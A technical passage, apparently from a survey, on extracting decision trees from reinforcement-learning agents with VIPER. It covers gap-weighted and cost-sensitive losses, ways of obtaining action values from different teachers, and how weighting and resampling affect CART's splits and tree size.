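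The true loss ranks the two policies correctly. The single mistake of "always left" adds 30 to the loss, because the teacher can no longer reach either reward. The first eight mistakes of "always right" add nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the room in time. The ninth adds 0.5, the difference between the two rewards. Both totals match the lemma.

| Policy | Disagreements | Return | Sum of true losses | Sum of gap-weighted errors |
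|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 moves | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 moves | 29.5 | 0.5 | 270 |

Bastani and colleagues state this result as Theorem 2.3. As the corridor gets longer, the error rate of "always left" tends to zero while its average true loss stays constant. For "always right", the average true loss tends to zero while the error rate stays constant. They use the example to show the gap between DAgger and Q-DAgger.

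But the theorem concerns only the true loss, and Q-DAgger minimises the gap-weighted one. The last column of the table shows that minimising the gap-weighted loss selects the same wrong student as DAgger. This happens because the action "down" is unavailable on nearly every square, and trying it there ends the episode with no reward. The worst action on squares 0 to 8 therefore has value 0, which makes the gap weight 30 on each of them, even though neither student ever moves down. As a result, "always right" incurs a loss of 30 for each of nine harmless or nearly harmless moves.

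The weights are correct if the minimum covers only the moves available on each square. The gap weight is then 0 on squares 0 to 7, 0.5 on square 8 and still 30 on square −8, so the totals are 30 for "always left" and 0.5 for "always right". Anyone who extracts a tree from an agent with many actions should therefore check which actions enter the minimum. If a robot had an emergency stop that ended the episode in any state, the gap weight would be the return still to come and would not measure how much the robot's other choices matter.

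### Where the weight overstates the cost

With two actions, as in cart-pole, the gap weight is exact as long as the teacher takes the better one. The tree can then disagree only by choosing the worse action, which loses the full gap.

With three or more actions, VIPER weights each state as if every mistake were the worst one. Suppose the action values in a state are 10, 9.9 and 0. The gap weight is 10, but choosing the second-best action loses only 0.1, so the weight overstates this mistake by a factor of 100. A second state with values 10, 4 and 4 has a gap weight of 6, so VIPER samples it less often, although any mistake there loses 6. If the tree easily avoids the worst action in the first state and only confuses the two good ones, its nodes would be better used on the second state.

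The weight can also keep the tree from using a good compromise action. A leaf in a Pong tree might contain two states. In one, "up" is worth 10, "stay" 9.9 and "down" 0. In the other, "down" is worth 10, "stay" 9.9 and "up" 0. The teacher's labels are "up" and "down", with equal weights, so the leaf takes one of them and loses 10 in the other state. "Stay" would lose only 0.1 in each, but the leaf can't take it because a leaf can only take an action that occurs among its labels. A larger tree could separate the two states, which is one way the weighting can lead to larger trees than necessary.

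A second NeurIPS reviewer wanted to see how other loss functions affect the size of the trees, and noted that the proofs about a finished tree do not depend on the loss used to fit it. The proofs therefore do not prevent anyone from using a more accurate loss.

### A separate cost for each action

The obvious improvement is to keep every action's cost in the training data instead of reducing the costs to one label and one weight. Fitting a classifier to such data is called cost-sensitive classification. In the Pong leaf above, the total costs are 10 for "up", 10 for "down" and 0.2 for "stay", so a tree that assigns each leaf the action with the lowest total cost would assign "stay".

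Ross and Bagnell proposed this for imitation four years before VIPER, in a method called AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). In each training episode, the current student acts until a randomly chosen time step, the program tries an action there, and the teacher acts for the rest of the episode. The program adds the state, the time step, the action tried and the cost from that point on to the dataset. Like DAgger, AggreVaTe keeps the data from all rounds, and it selects each new student to have the lowest total cost on them.

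Collecting data this way yields only one example per episode, for one action, which is a serious drawback if the teacher is a person or a slow planner. Ross and Bagnell also allow for a teacher that supplies the costs itself. A teacher network that outputs a value for every action provides all the costs for a state at once. VIPER already needs these values to compute the gap weight, so using them here requires no extra queries to the teacher.

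The guarantee has the same form as before. After enough rounds, the student's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most Tε_class, where ε_class is the average extra cost of the actions chosen by the best policy in the class, compared with the lowest-cost actions. Because ε_class uses the actual extra cost of each action taken, the guarantee no longer needs a worst-case assumption. In the corridor, ε_class would be small for "always right" and large for "always left". The guarantee still requires a no-regret learner, which CART is not.

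A convenient way to handle separate costs is to predict the cost of each action and take the action with the lowest prediction, but this can work very badly with trees. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) fitted regression trees to the teacher's action values. On cart-pole, the average return never exceeded 26.4 out of a maximum of 200, whatever the tree's size. Every tree also got the lowest score in the table on mountain car (−200) and acrobot (−500). A likely reason is that action values differ far more between states than between the actions in one state. A regression tree would then use its splits to predict how good a state is, which doesn't help it choose an action.

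Ross and Bagnell themselves describe a further weakness of AggreVaTe. Suppose two roads lead to the goal, a short one between two cliffs and a long, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road, but the student cannot. The short road has the lower cost for the teacher, so the student learns to take it and eventually falls off, although it would have arrived safely by the long road.

The gap weight has the same problem, since it also assumes that the teacher acts after the mistake. This is consistent with the lemma, under which the losses add up exactly. The sum includes the loss from the student's fall, but that loss is assigned to the point on the narrow road where the student steers wrongly. At the fork, the loss for taking the narrow road is zero. Each refit treats the states in the table as given, so nothing in the data favors avoiding a road the student cannot drive.

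### The policy-improvement criterion

Li and colleagues apply separate action costs to decision trees. They start from the advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the negative of the true loss. With discounted rewards, the student's return equals the teacher's return plus the sum of advantages along the student's episodes. This is Lemma 2.1 in another notation. It also underlies a well-known family of methods for training deep agents, and the name "policy improvement" comes from there.

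Unlike VIPER, their method, Dpic, uses only states that the teacher visited. The reason is that states from the student's episodes affect the tree's structure even if the teacher would never encounter them, which can make the tree less faithful to the teacher. The objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{s\in D_{\pi^*}} -A(s,\mathrm{T}(s))$$

where D_π* is the set of the teacher's states and T(s) is the tree's action. Strictly, each state should also have a factor for how much more or less often the tree visits it than the teacher does. Li and colleagues leave this factor out, which is reasonable only if the tree behaves much like the teacher. A small tree may not, so they add a penalty for every disagreement:

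$$\sum_{s\in D_{\pi^*}} -A(s,\mathrm{T}(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{T}(s)\ne\pi^*(s)]$$

With a large α the method becomes behaviour cloning, and with α at zero only the costs count.

Growing the tree also requires a different way to score splits. Li and colleagues use the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the total cost is spread over the actions. The more natural score is the reduction in total cost when each side of the split takes its cheapest action, but often the same action is cheapest on both sides of every possible split. Every split then scores zero, and the algorithm has to choose arbitrarily, even if one of them would allow a very useful split further down. Entropy can detect progress before the cheapest action changes.

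The comparison covered three classic control tasks, with ten runs per setting. The table below shows average returns on cart-pole. "Offline VIPER" is VIPER's gap-weighted sampling applied only to the teacher's states.

| Size limit | Behaviour cloning | Offline VIPER | Action costs alone | Action costs with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
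| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

(The size limits probably count only tests, because a tree with a single leaf always pushes the same way and could hardly reach 70.)

Action costs alone do very poorly in small trees. Li and colleagues attribute this to the missing factor for how often the tree visits each state, and to the extra distinctions that the costs force the tree to make. Neither explanation is convincing for cart-pole. It has only two actions, so the gap weight is exact, and offline VIPER and the pure action costs should rank any two trees in the same order. Both also use only the teacher's states, yet at a limit of three offline VIPER reaches 171.7 and the pure action costs reach 17.8. The difference must come from the sampling or from how the trees were grown,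 perhaps from the entropy score, so it is not evidence against separate costs as such.

Mountain car and acrobot have three actions, so the two objectives differ there. Action costs alone beat offline VIPER in 8 of the 12 settings on these tasks. With the penalty, they beat it in 16 of 18 settings over all three tasks. These results are encouraging, but Li and colleagues tried five values of α and kept the one with the best returns, an advantage the other methods did not have. The penalised version beats plain behaviour cloning in 11 settings, ties in one and loses in six.

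In the same results, offline VIPER beats behaviour cloning in only 3 of the 18 settings and ties in two, so weighting the teacher's states by their gap does not automatically improve a tree. These are easy tasks on which cloning already works well, and the test leaves out the student's states, which VIPER normally uses.

On Atari Pong, Li and colleagues limited the trees to a size of 80 and used three random seeds. Adding their objective to offline VIPER raised the return from −7.6 to 21.0, about the same as standard VIPER, without ever running the tree to collect data. The new trees also visited states closer to the teacher's, with a maximum mean discrepancy (a measure of distance between distributions) of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for standard VIPER. Pong has three actions, and often two of them are about equally good, so separate costs for each action should help most on this kind of task.

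The experiments also included a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator, each with about 200 features. The penalised trees had the highest average return of all the trees in both. They scored 195.2 against 189.3 for offline VIPER in the fighting game, and 16.0 against 15.6 in the simulator. The reported spreads are between 7 and 19 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

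### Weightings from 2025 and 2026

Some papers still use the original gap weight, for instance the large comparison by Kohler and colleagues. Several recent papers change or drop it, usually because it assumes a few discrete actions, which does not fit their problem.

If the action is a continuous number, such as a steering angle, there is no short list of action values to take the minimum of. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules from agents with continuous actions, uses an unweighted version of VIPER as one of its baselines so that the baseline works with any deterministic teacher. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the teacher's value estimates to decide where the student gets more detail, rather than to weight states. The student divides the state space into regions with a simple linear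 policy in each, and the method adds another region where the student's value is too low according to the teacher's value network.

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, weight each example by its return. Their teacher adjusts the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm to help balance the electricity grid, and the student is a sum of simple curves and heatmaps instead of a single tree. The return is a questionable measure of how much a decision matters. For example, an upright pole with many steps to go has a high return but a gap weight of zero. Bruninx and colleagues ran into a version of this problem because any controller loses money in some periods, so they used the extra profit over a simple price rule, which is closer to a gap. In a test on six months of data, the weighting left the student's fit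 to the teacher's actions unchanged but, as intended, lowered the mean cost slightly, from 0.63 to 0.58 euros per megawatt of capacity per 15-minute period.

Separate costs for each action are easiest to use when a decision has no later consequences. In *Piece of CAKE*, Zhao and Marcus (2026) train a program to choose between several implementations of the same database operation for each small batch of data. The implementations all give the same result at different speeds, and the choice for one batch does not affect the next. The program can therefore run all of them on a batch and measure how long each one takes. Once it has learned enough, it converts what it has learned into a "regret tree", whose splits minimise the time lost rather than the number of wrong choices. This is close to an ideal case for cost-sensitive trees because the costs are measured rather than estimated by a network,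 and they do not depend on the assumption that a teacher will choose the later actions.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives a sequential example, in which a provider of language models must decide how to route users to stronger or weaker models when its computers are busy. The teacher is a policy computed by dynamic programming rather than a neural network, so its action values are exact for the simplified model of the system. The tree's objective is the extra cost of its action over the best one, summed over all states and weighted by how often the teacher visits each state. This is the true loss from Lemma 2.1, except that the lemma weights states by how often the tree visits them.

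Sanabria tested trees of depth three in simulations of five providers, built from public data. In the Anthropic simulation, the tree cost $9.44 million over 24 hours and the teacher cost $9.40 million. For OpenAI, both cost $1.78 million. The tree also matched the teacher for DeepSeek and Kimi, but this is weak evidence because the teacher takes the same action all day in those simulations. For Google, the tree cost $88.87 million and the teacher cost $9.21 million.

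In the Google simulation, the teacher switches to weaker models shortly before a surge in demand at three in the morning, so it never builds up a long queue. States with a long queue therefore have almost no weight in the objective, and a tree that switches too late ends up in states it was not trained to handle. Sanabria does not test this explanation, but the pattern is the one DAgger was designed to prevent. Exact action costs do not prevent it if they are summed over the wrong states.

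## Getting action values from different kinds of teacher

To weight a state, VIPER needs a value for every action in that state, including actions the teacher would never take. A NeurIPS reviewer of the VIPER paper noted this requirement and considered it reasonable. How well a teacher meets it depends on the algorithm that trained the teacher. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues took the values from a deep Q-network. For toy Pong and a cart-pole task in which the cart must move right, their teachers had only action probabilities. In another cart-pole experiment, the teacher was a classical controller.

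Some errors in the teacher's action values are harmless. If a teacher overestimates every action in a state by 50, the error cancels in the gap weight. If every gap is twice its true size, VIPER still samples states with the same probabilities, because these depend only on the ratios between weights. The harmful errors affect some actions more than others, and by different amounts in different states. *ADDQ* (2025) similarly notes that, in training Q-networks, an equal shift in all values does not change which action is best, but local differences in overestimation mislead the agent.

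### Deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network teacher takes the action with the highest estimated value, so V(s) is its highest output and the gap weight is the highest output minus the lowest. A public reimplementation, Safe RL Team's *viper verifiable reinforcement learning*, computes its sample weights this way, directly from the teacher.

The outputs are not exactly the action values in VIPER's theory. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, training moves Q(s,a) towards

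$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

γ is the discount factor. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 459 steps ahead counts for 1 per cent of its size, so the gap leaves out most of the harm a mistake does in the distant future.

Because of the maximum, the network also estimates the best achievable return, while the gap weight should be based on the return the teacher would achieve. The two are the same if the estimates are exact, but a trained network's estimates are not. Suppose a cart-pole teacher has 100 steps left and a wrong push would send the cart quickly towards the edge. Perfect play after that push might still earn 99, but the teacher would earn 30 because it has rarely seen such states. If the network's estimate is close to 99, the gap weight is about 1 when it should be 70.

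Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also makes the learned values too high on average. Suppose three actions are each worth 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 10.85 on average, and training passes the excess back to earlier states. Double DQN, a common remedy, uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this reduced overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 on 49 Atari games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls Double DQN only a partial solution.

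This effect distorts the gap weight twice, because the gap uses the minimum as well as the maximum. In the same example, the lowest estimate is 9.15 on average, so the average gap is 1.7 even though all the actions are equally good. With the 18 actions of the full Atari controller, it would be 3.6. Noise therefore adds weight to states where the choice of action doesn't matter, and it adds more when there are more actions.

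In practice, errors in action values depend on one another. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) attributes some overestimation to how a network generalises. Successive states look alike, so a reward that raises the value of "up" in one state also raises it in the next. If this inflates the value of the teacher's highest-valued action more than the values of the others, the gap between them widens even though the choice of action matters no more than before.

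Value estimates are often least reliable for bad actions, because an agent in training soon learns to avoid them. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) analyses a related problem that arises when a second policy sometimes acts in the agent's place. The estimates for actions the agent does not get to execute then depend on old data and on generalisation from other states. A Q-network's old data may come from a time when the agent played badly after any action, and the minimum in the gap weight selects these poorly tested values.

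### Log probabilities in place of values

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly and don't need a Q function. For teachers trained this way, Bastani and colleagues set

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi^*(s,a)$$

where π*(s,a) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s. The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, in addition to the usual reward. The best policy for this combined objective is

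$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$$

where Q and V include future bonuses. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). V(s) is the same for every action, so the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two action values. The gap weight needs only such differences. A larger or smaller bonus divides all of them by the same constant, which has no effect on VIPER's sampling.

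Economists use the same equations to infer people's preferences from their choices, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. They can recover the Q values themselves from the log probabilities and the rewards by solving a system of linear equations.

The argument holds only if the teacher is the best policy for the objective with the bonus. Many policy-gradient agents train with a small bonus or none, and training stops before they reach the optimum. Without a bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the best action, even if that action is only slightly better. As training continues, the probabilities of the other actions approach zero and their logarithms fall without limit, so the gap depends partly on how long training lasted.

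With log probabilities, the gap weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. If a teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the gap is log 98, or about 4.6. If in another state it gives them 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001, the gap is about 13.1. VIPER draws the second state almost three times as often, although its two best actions are nearly tied and a tree that confuses them loses almost nothing. Ordinary gap weights also overstate such mistakes, but they cannot exceed the return at stake, while log-probability gaps can grow without limit.

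The problem remains when there are only two actions, because the log-probability gap measures the teacher's confidence, which can be high even when the choice doesn't matter. When the pole is nearly upright, a cart-pole teacher might push left with probability 0.99 out of a habit that training had no reason to correct. Either push would do, but the gap is 4.6. In a rare state where the pole is about to fall, the same teacher might give the right action a probability of only 0.6, for a gap of 0.4. VIPER would then draw the harmless state 11 times as often as the critical one.

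In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) ran VIPER with a PPO teacher and instead weighted each state by the margin between the two highest logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. This margin equals the difference between the two highest log probabilities, so it is 4.6 in the first three-action state above and 0.000002 in the second. That corrects the ranking of the two states if the tree only ever confuses the two best actions. But a state where the two best actions are nearly tied gets almost no weight even if the third is disastrous, so training does little to stop the tree from choosing the third. The margin represents the smallest loss from a mistake, whereas VIPER's weight represents the largest, so the upper bound behind Q-DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

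Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train simple linear policies using the teacher's advantages instead of its confidence. In financial trading, their motivating example, the choice of whether to buy an asset usually makes little difference to profit, but at a few moments the price moves sharply and the student must act as the teacher does. Advantages distinguish these moments from the rest even if the teacher is equally confident throughout.

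### Whether the gap matches the return lost

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of gap against simulated losses. They trained APE-X, which builds on the deep Q-network, and A3C, which learns a policy, on Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game. They computed the difference between the highest and lowest Q values for APE-X, and between the highest and lowest log probabilities for A3C. To simulate losses, they replaced the agent's actions with random ones for between 1 and 32 steps, let it play on, and measured how much discounted reward it lost.

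The relationship between the gap and the loss from a random action was noisy and weak. In Beamrider, a single random action rarely caused the A3C agent a large loss unless the gap was above 5, and the loss was about zero in many of the states with the largest gaps. In Pong, the A3C agent won by an average of 20 to 21 points out of 21, but its network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with gaps between 4 and 8, so even a nearly perfect player can be a poor source of weights.

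The test is an imperfect check of the gap weight because the weight concerns the worst action, while the test substitutes a random action, which may be harmless or even the one the agent would have taken. Grushin and colleagues considered substituting the agent's lowest-ranked action instead, but found that it might not be bad. This is also a problem for VIPER, because its weight depends on the value of that action.

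The gap is still informative. It was among the top 5 per cent just before 47 per cent of the A3C agent's losses in Beamrider, and just before 22 per cent of APE-X's. A3C's log probabilities did better here than APE-X's Q values, but the two agents also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that log probabilities are better in general.

Research on language-model agents suggests that an agent can be less confident in states where its decision matters more. *CARL* (2025) found clearly higher action entropy, meaning that the agent spread its probability over more actions, in states where the decision had a large effect on the outcome. With two actions, higher entropy always means a smaller log-probability gap, so VIPER would give such states less weight. Language-model agents are very different from a cart-pole controller, but the result is a reason to check that the gap is larger in important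 states before using log probabilities as weights.

### Critics that learn only V

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates values. In PPO and A3C the critic usually estimates only V(s), but the gap weight also needs Q-values. Kohler and colleagues therefore ruled out Q-DAgger for their PPO teachers. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) notes that multi-agent actor-critic methods, however, often do learn a Q function during centralised training.

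If the simulator can save and restore a state, V is enough for a rough estimate of Q. The program tries each action for one step, adds the reward to the critic's value for the next state, and restores the simulator. But a bad action often leads to a state the teacher rarely visits, where the critic's value is least reliable.

Full rollouts estimate Q(s,a) without a critic. The program restores the state, takes an action, lets the teacher choose the remaining actions and records the return. Q(s,a) is defined as the expected return, so the average over enough repetitions estimates it. If a deterministic environment cannot restore a state, the program can reach it by replaying the episode's actions from the start.

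Estimating action values from rollouts takes a lot of computation. Grushin and colleagues followed each rollout for 459 steps and ran at least 10 trials per estimate. They tested 1,000 moments for each of four combinations of game and agent, with six lengths of disturbance. This came to roughly 110 million simulated steps and took on the order of a week on a computer with an eight-core processor and one graphics card. VIPER collected 800 episodes on Atari Pong. If each episode had 1,000 states, the same procedure for three actions would take about 11 billion steps, 100 times as many. If the game and teacher are both deterministic, one trial per action is enough, which reduces the total to about 1.1 billion.

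Another option is to train a Q-network for the finished teacher using fitted Q evaluation. This method replaces the maximum in the training target with the value of the teacher's next action, so the network estimates the return the teacher would achieve. The data must include actions the teacher would not choose. VIPER's trees take many such actions, so their episodes could supply the data if the program also stored the trees' actions and the rewards.

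A network fitted this way can still be badly calibrated, meaning its predictions are systematically too high or too low. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested corrections on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the best reported one reduced the calibration error by 21 to 23 per cent. This correction would help VIPER less than that figure suggests, because it depends only on the predicted value. If the network predicts the same value for a harmless action and a disastrous one, the corrected values are also the same. The test also used only actions in the recorded data, so it doesn't show how accurate the values are for other actions.

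In a small environment, a program can calculate action values exactly. Garrido-Merchán did this for policies in a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states. This is the most reliable method when possible, but it requires a complete model of the environment and a list of its states.

### Continuous actions

Some critics, such as those of the algorithm SAC, estimate Q for any continuous action, so a program could look for the action with the lowest Q by searching a grid or running a numerical optimiser. The search would often end at an extreme action, such as full force in the wrong direction, for which the critic had little training data. To limit overestimation, SAC trains on the lower of two critics' estimates. The two estimates are likely to differ most for actions that are rare in the training data, so using the lower one can make extreme actions look even worse.

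Finding the exact minimum would not solve the problem, because the gap weight measures the loss from the worst action, while a regression tree usually misses the teacher's action by a small amount. Suppose steering ranges from −1 to 1. In one state the best action is 0 and an error of size e loses 10e², so the worst action loses 10 and an error of 0.1 loses 0.1. In another state the best action is 0.9 and an error of size e loses 3e². The worst action there, −1, loses 10.8, so this state has the larger gap weight even though an error of 0.1 loses only 0.03. A better weight would be the curvature, the 10 or the 3 in these formulas, because it determines how much small errors lose.

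Critics can also get the curvature wrong. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies a control problem that is simple enough to solve exactly, but in which the agent cannot see the whole state. At the best policy available to the agent, the critic's curvature was 16.7, while the true curvature was 1.11. VIPER's sampling would not change if the critic overestimated curvature by the same factor everywhere, but it would if the factor were larger in states where more information is hidden.

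Some methods don't use action values. *ORCAID* collects states with DAgger and keeps those where the student's and teacher's actions differ significantly, so it selects states by the size of the error instead of how much reward the error loses. *DiVeR* (2026), which trains a program to choose between a robot's candidate actions, samples several actions from the robot's policy in each state and gives more weight to states where the samples differ more. *CARL* also gives more weight to uncertain states, whereas the log-probability gap usually gives them less.

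Bastani and colleagues extracted a regression tree from a PPO teacher for half-cheetah, which also has continuous actions. They do not explain whether or how they weighted the states.

### A teacher that can stabilise the pole

Accurate action values measure only what the teacher's reward measures. Bastani and colleagues encountered this when they tried to prove that a cart-pole controller was stable, meaning that from any start near the upright position, the cart and pole eventually settle there. Their policy-gradient network and the tree they extracted from it both achieved the full return of 200, but neither was stable. The reward depends only on keeping the pole up, so a policy that rocks it forever gets the same return as one that brings it to rest. Even exact Q values would show no loss for an action that merely keeps the pole rocking.

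Bastani and colleagues therefore changed the teacher to an iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), a controller that calculates its actions from a model of the physics. It approximates the motion as linear and assigns a cost that grows with the squares of the distance from the target and the force used. This simplified problem has an exact solution, which also gives the cost-to-go, the total future cost from a state. The controller then repeats the approximation around its latest plan. They planned 50 steps ahead with three iterations. Because this can be slow, they used a single precomputed linear controller when all four state values were within 0.05 of zero.

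They took the action values from the cost-to-go in the final iteration:

$$Q(s,a) = -J_T(s), \qquad J_T(s) = s^{\top} P_T\, s$$

The matrix P_T comes from the regulator's solution. The printed formula doesn't contain the action, so every action in a state would have the same value and every gap weight would be zero. The formula should presumably use the cost of the state the action leads to, but the paper doesn't state this.

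The extracted tree had three nodes, and each of its two leaves computed the force to apply as a linear function of the state instead of giving a fixed action. The tree achieved a return of 200, and an automatic solver took 3.9 seconds to prove it stable for a close polynomial approximation of the physics. The proof covers at least all states in which each of the four state values is within 0.03 of zero. Cart-pole episodes start with values up to 0.05 from zero, so some starting states fall outside this range. Unlike many deep reinforcement learning agents, the regulator needs a model of the physics, but the stability proof needs one anyway.

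## Fitting the tree, setting its size and choosing which one to keep

Once every state in the dataset has a label and a gap weight, CART fits a tree to the data. Bastani and colleagues resample the dataset in proportion to the weights and run ordinary CART on the result. The alternative is to give CART the original dataset along with the weights, which it then sums instead of counting examples.

Both methods aim at the same tree. Let w_i be the weight of state i, a_i its label and W the sum of all the weights. A random draw picks state i with probability w_i/W, so the expected error of a given tree π on one draw is

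$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\,\mathbb{1}[\pi(s_i)\ne a_i] \;=\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\pi(s_i)\ne a_i]$$

The sum on the right is the weighted error on the full dataset. W is the same for every tree, so both methods rank trees in the same order on average.

CART chooses its splits by Gini impurity, however, not by error. With sample weights, the share of action k in a group D becomes a share of the weight:

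$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{i\in D,\;a_i=k} w_i}{\sum_{i\in D} w_i}$$

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019), a method that combines several trees, uses the same formula to fit trees to weighted examples. With resampling, the measured impurity of a group that received m draws is, on average, 1 − 1/m times its true value. The error is negligible with thousands of draws, but with ten the measured impurity is on average 10 per cent too low.

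### One split by hand

A more extreme version of the earlier ten-state example shows the arithmetic behind a weighted split. Nine states are ordinary, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the teacher goes left in five of them and right in four. The tenth is a critical state with a weight of 10, where the teacher goes right. CART can choose between two tests:

- Test A puts the five "left" states and the critical state on one side and the four ordinary "right" states on the other.
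- Test B puts four "left" and two "right" states on one side, and one "left" state, two ordinary "right" states and the critical state on the other.

For two actions, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of either action. Without weights, the scores are

$$G_A = \tfrac{6}{10}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{4}{10}\cdot 0 = 0.167$$

$$G_B = \tfrac{6}{10}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{4}{10}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = 0.417$$

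CART therefore chooses test A. With weights, the total is 10.9 instead of 10, and the critical state accounts for 10 of it:

$$G_A = \tfrac{10.5}{10.9}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{10.5}\cdot\tfrac{10}{10.5} + \tfrac{0.4}{10.9}\cdot 0 = 0.087$$

$$G_B = \tfrac{0.6}{10.9}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{0.4}{0.6}\cdot\tfrac{0.2}{0.6} + \tfrac{10.3}{10.9}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{0.1}{10.3}\cdot\tfrac{10.2}{10.3} = 0.043$$

Now CART chooses test B. If the tree stops after this one test, it agrees with the teacher in seven of the ten states, and its three errors have a total weight of 0.3. The unweighted tree agrees in nine states, but its only error is in the critical state, which has a weight of 10.

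The weights have to affect the choice of test as well as the leaf labels. If CART chose test A without weights and then labelled the leaves by weight, the leaf with the critical state would become "right", since 10 outweighs 0.5. Both leaves would then be labelled "right", and the tree would get all five "left" states wrong. By the weighted score, test A is nearly useless, because it lowers the impurity only from 0.0875 before any split to 0.0874.

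### The noise that resampling adds

In the same example, a resampled training set of ten draws would contain about nine copies of the critical state. It would have a 42 per cent chance of containing nothing else, in which case the tree would be a single leaf. With 1,000 draws, each ordinary state would appear about nine times on average, but one might appear five times and another 13 times. Sample weights give exactly the intended proportions every time.

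Behrouz, Lécuyer and colleagues (2022), in *Fast optimization of weighted sparse decision trees*, compared three ways of applying weights: using them directly, rounding them to whole numbers and copying each example that many times, and sampling examples in proportion to them. Sampling was the fastest and the least accurate. They describe its effect as added variance, not bias. But their algorithm searches for an optimal tree instead of growing one greedily, and it is fast because it counts unweighted errors compactly. Using weights directly made it about 100 times slower. In CART, adding up weights takes about as long as counting, so the main argument for sampling in their setting does not apply to VIPER.

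Sampling noise is small for a whole tree and larger for its lower branches. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value, there is a less than 0.1 per cent chance that a fixed tree's error on 10,000 draws differs from its weighted error by more than two percentage points. However, a group near the bottom of the tree may contain only 20 draws, and several of them may be copies of one state, so chance can easily decide the split there.

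Copies also interfere with the minimum leaf size. If the user requires at least five examples in every leaf, a critical state with nine copies can have a leaf to itself after resampling. With sample weights, the same state counts as one example and has to share a leaf. scikit-learn can instead require each leaf to hold a minimum share of the total weight, which treats resampling and weighting alike. If the user sets some examples aside to test the tree, copies of the same state may end up in both the training and test sets, which would make the tree's agreement with the teacher look better than it is.

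Safe RL Team's reimplementation passes the gap weights to scikit-learn's tree as sample weights, although the published algorithm resamples. The researchers' own package, *VIPER*, also depends on scikit-learn, whose trees accept weights, so the software doesn't require resampling. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends the method to several agents, keeps the resampling.

Sample weights are the better default for CART. Resampling is useful when the tree-fitting program does not accept weights or the dataset is too large to fit a tree to all of it. Vasic and colleagues, for example, ran 40 rounds and trained each tree on at most 200,000 samples.

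### Depth limits, leaf limits and pruning

Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one action or no test can separate the remaining examples. The simplest limit is a maximum depth. It caps the number of comparisons per decision but only loosely limits the tree's size, since a tree of depth 16 can have up to 65,536 leaves. A maximum number of leaves caps the size directly. CORE Robotics Lab's *ICCT Implementation* (2022), the code for a study of readable driving controllers, limits its imitation baseline to 16 or 32 leaves this way, depending on the task.

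Depth limits and leaf limits use the weights differently. With a depth limit, CART extends every branch as far as the limit allows, even where no mistake would matter much. With a leaf limit, scikit-learn always splits the leaf that gives the largest drop in total weighted impurity, so if all the states in one branch have tiny weights, it splits other branches first.

Limiting the tree's size also makes the weights matter. A tree large enough to match every label in the dataset has no errors for the weights to distribute. The ten-state example shows that the effect can even reverse at sizes between a small tree and one that matches every label. Suppose that after the first split, one further test on either side is enough to separate the two actions.

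| Leaves allowed | Weight of errors without weighting | Weight of errors with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With three leaves, the unweighted tree starts with test A and uses its second test to separate the critical state, which makes it perfect. The weighted tree starts with test B, which leaves both sides mixed, and its second test can fix only one of them. Weighting led CART to the best single test, which was not the best first test for a larger tree. Because CART splits greedily, this can happen with any weights, which is a reason to try several sizes instead of assuming that a weighted tree is better at each one.

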